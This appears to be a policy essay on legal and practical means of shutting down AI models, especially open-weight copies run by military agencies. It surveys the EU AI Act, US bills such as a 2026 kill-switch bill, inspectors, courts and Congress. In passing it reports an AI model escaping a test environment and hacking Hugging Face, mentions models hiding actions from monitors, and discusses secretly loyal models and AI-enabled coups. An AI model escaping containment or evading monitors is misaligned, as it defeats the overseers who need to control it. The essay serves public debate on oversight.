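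The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a tax office running a model but not a defence ministry's targeting system that uses the same model. The Act also exempts developers of open models from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer can recall downloaded weights only if every holder cooperates.

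The U.S. bill most like SB 1047's shutdown clause is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An OpenAI model had just escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

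The bill covers a company that operates a model built with more than $100 million of computing, offers it through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model and cut off its users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Serious incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people and a model hiding its actions from a monitor.

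Lieu confirmed on CNBC that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because users can change a published model however they want, but he did not rule out including them in an "alert system" later. The Homeland Security Department could also widen the bill's coverage by rule, since it would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, but no rule could give a developer access to a machine it can't find.

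The bill contains no exemption for copies in military use. Read literally, it might require Anthropic to have a kill switch for Claude, a closed model, even after the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic told a court that it has no such switch, and Pentagon officials said they feared the company having that power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the government would decide when to order a shutdown. The company would still hold the means to carry one out, however, and a defence department that disliked this would have a new reason to prefer open weights.

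Other federal bills focus on the release of models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A Senate draft from September would have given the government a similar power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

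An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addresses open models most explicitly. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

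| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop | Power over an agency's air-gapped open copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Dangerous releases, and models the developer controls | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Supply of models in the EU, and some civilian uses | None if the use is purely military |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Large hosted models | None as written |
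| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 | Release of untested models, including open ones | Only before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Release without government approval | Only before publication |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release of unsafe models, and dangerous models in an emergency | Mainly before publication |

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is the most interesting of these for a copy an agency already holds. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An order to the developer would not stop such a copy. An order to whoever runs it might, but the Commerce Secretary would then be telling the Defense Secretary to switch off a military system, and the president would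 presumably decide.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It listed the release of weights among the changes that could call for a new risk assessment. Developers would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with a published model, but not what the Pentagon might lawfully do with it.

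Existing state laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Even the reporting rules might not cover the invented fault, because the developer found it in its own laboratory before it hurt anyone. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm.

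### The dilemma for lawmakers

A shutdown duty placed on developers will be either too narrow or too broad. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, it won't apply to the copies at any of the three offices. If it covers every copy, the developer can comply only by never publishing the weights, which amounts to a ban on open release for any model large enough to qualify. Hospitals, universities and start-ups would then lose access to such models because developers can't shut down copies outside their control.

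Testing before release is a reasonable compromise for dangers that people know how to test for, such as help with biological weapons. It works less well for faults that appear only in a particular job, because a developer testing a general-purpose model would have little reason to check, for example, how it summarises target files.

Lawmakers could instead put the duty on whoever runs the model, without restricting publication. Congress could require each agency to record which models it holds, name an official who can stop them, follow developers' warnings and keep a fallback. The Kill Switch Act already suggests moving work to a backup system or an earlier version of a model, and an agency with open weights can easily keep the earlier version in storage.

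Such a law would leave the executive branch largely policing itself, and it would do nothing about foreign armies' copies. But for the three American offices it would accomplish more than any duty on the developer, because it would apply to the people who can turn the model off.

### Who could turn it off

The officers in charge can stop using the model, as the Air Force did when it closed its chatbot NIPRGPT. To act on the developer's warning, an officer must know that the office's software includes the model, which version it is and whether the fault affects the office's work. The officer also needs to know what would fail without the model. If nobody remembers how to prepare the summaries by hand, the officer might decide that flawed summaries are better than none, especially during a war.

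The second office's contractor is more likely than the office to recognise the warning, because it chose the base model and knows what it changed. Its staff may also have access to the closed network. But a contractor that shut down a military system on its own judgement would probably be in breach of contract, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic it would also worry about its other government work. The contractor is more useful for passing the warning on, provided the developer gives it enough detail to reproduce the fault.

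The cloud company can stop the third office's copy because it runs the machines. It needs to know which customers use the affected file, but it can find out without reading their documents. Microsoft similarly learned something about Unit 8200's activities from its own business records. The first office has neither a contractor nor a host, so if its commander doesn't hear the warning or ignores it, nobody outside the government can intervene directly.

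Inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside federal agencies, can demand documents and interview staff, but they would need to know the system exists and have someone able to test it. They can recommend a shutdown but can't order one, and the law lets the Defense Secretary block some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries into operations and intelligence. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, so an inspector general who challenges the department's leaders has little job protection.

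A court can order an agency to stop an unlawful use, but only after someone sues and shows that the use has harmed them or is about to. People seldom know that a secret system has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. Months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Another group of plaintiffs could sue because a leaked order named their phone company, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful.

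The following month Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection. Congress has the broadest power of anyone on this list, since it can forbid a use, refuse to pay for it or ban a particular model, as it did when it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek. But it acts slowly and depends on what officials, inspectors or leakers tell it. It is well suited to deciding whether the military may use AI to choose targets at all, but not to dealing with a newly discovered fault.

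### Private veto and public control

The faulty model is an easy case because the developer and the agency want the same thing. They disagree when a model works well and the developer objects to its use. Open weights take away the developer's power to refuse, and people differ on whether that is a loss.

The best argument for government control is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepts that a company may decline to sell for uses it considers unsafe, but argues that limits on military AI belong "in statute and doctrine". If contract pressure can remove a safeguard, everyone will treat it as negotiable. The Pentagon's later deals with other AI companies support this, because they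 appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

In a Tech Policy Press essay, Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins call for the government to regain abilities it lost through outsourcing. They write that it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. They trace the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies to the 1980s and 1990s, when the government increasingly outsourced its technology and lost much of its own capacity to build and maintain weapons. They cite Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing battlefield data with AI, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir took over the contract and the programme continued. The protest prompted much more public debate about automated warfare than about whether the military should outsource this work at all.

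Toh and Mullins would let the military buy commercial technology, but they want the government to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts itself, especially the systems that supply data to the models. They also want it to accept that this will be expensive and inefficient at first. Open weights suit this plan because staff can learn by testing and changing a model they hold. In the invented case, an office with this expertise might have found the missing hospitals before the developer did.

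The weakest step in the argument is the one from agency control to public control. A skilled Pentagon team would be good at finding faults, since its commanders want reliable tools, but it would be poorly placed to stop a use those commanders wanted. Elections help only if voters or their representatives know what the agency is doing, and a downloaded model on a closed network is easier to hide than a contract with a company whose employees may protest. The argument therefore holds only if Congress and the inspectors general have technical experts of their own.

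The case for other checks starts with the people AI might replace. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and transatlantic policy, gives the example of a National Security Agency linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. Such a linguist would be so rare that the agency would have to reserve their time for important targets. A model that handles every dialect at once removes that limit and brings the cost of watching one more person close to zero. Rostoum describes a similar change in military targeting, where AI can suggest more targets and leave less time to review each one. Restrictions inside the model limit this, though the government objects that they reduce the system's speed and scale.

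*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. Someone planning a coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader would need far fewer people. The paper recommends that AI systems follow the law and that no one person or small group control the military's AI.

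*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that an AI agent working for a government should be loyal to its superiors only within the law, and should refuse orders to break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody elected the developer, because the model would be enforcing rules made by legislators and courts. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach has become practical because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text, so nobody has to translate each law into computer code.

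The proposal has two weaknesses when the government holds the weights. First, an agency can train a refusal away, and a leader planning a coup would have every reason to do so. A law could forbid such training, but somebody would have to enforce it against the people most likely to break it. Second, a law-following model wouldn't settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Amodei was worried about surveillance that existing law might allow, and a law-following model would carry it out. In unclear cases, it would also rely on someone's interpretation of the law, most likely that of the agency's own lawyers.

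A developer's veto doesn't always protect against abuse of power, either. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a company's leaders could make a model secretly loyal to themselves, or keep the strongest systems for their own use. Publishing weights makes it harder for anyone to monopolise a powerful model. It also lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties, though nobody can yet do this reliably. But it also lets a government make an obedient system without anyone's permission.

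Losing the developer's veto seems to matter less than losing the publicity that a refusal brings. A single company's veto can be mistaken or self-interested, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after both Google and Anthropic refused.

Outside inspectors could uncover some of what a company's refusal would have revealed. An inspector could compute a short digital fingerprint from an agency's weights file and compare it with that of the tested and approved version. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so the inspector could tell if the agency had retrained the model, though not why. The inspector would also need to see the model's instructions and usage records, because an agency can misuse a model without altering it. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. For models that agencies run themselves,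 the evaluators would have to work inside the agencies and report to someone outside the chain of command.
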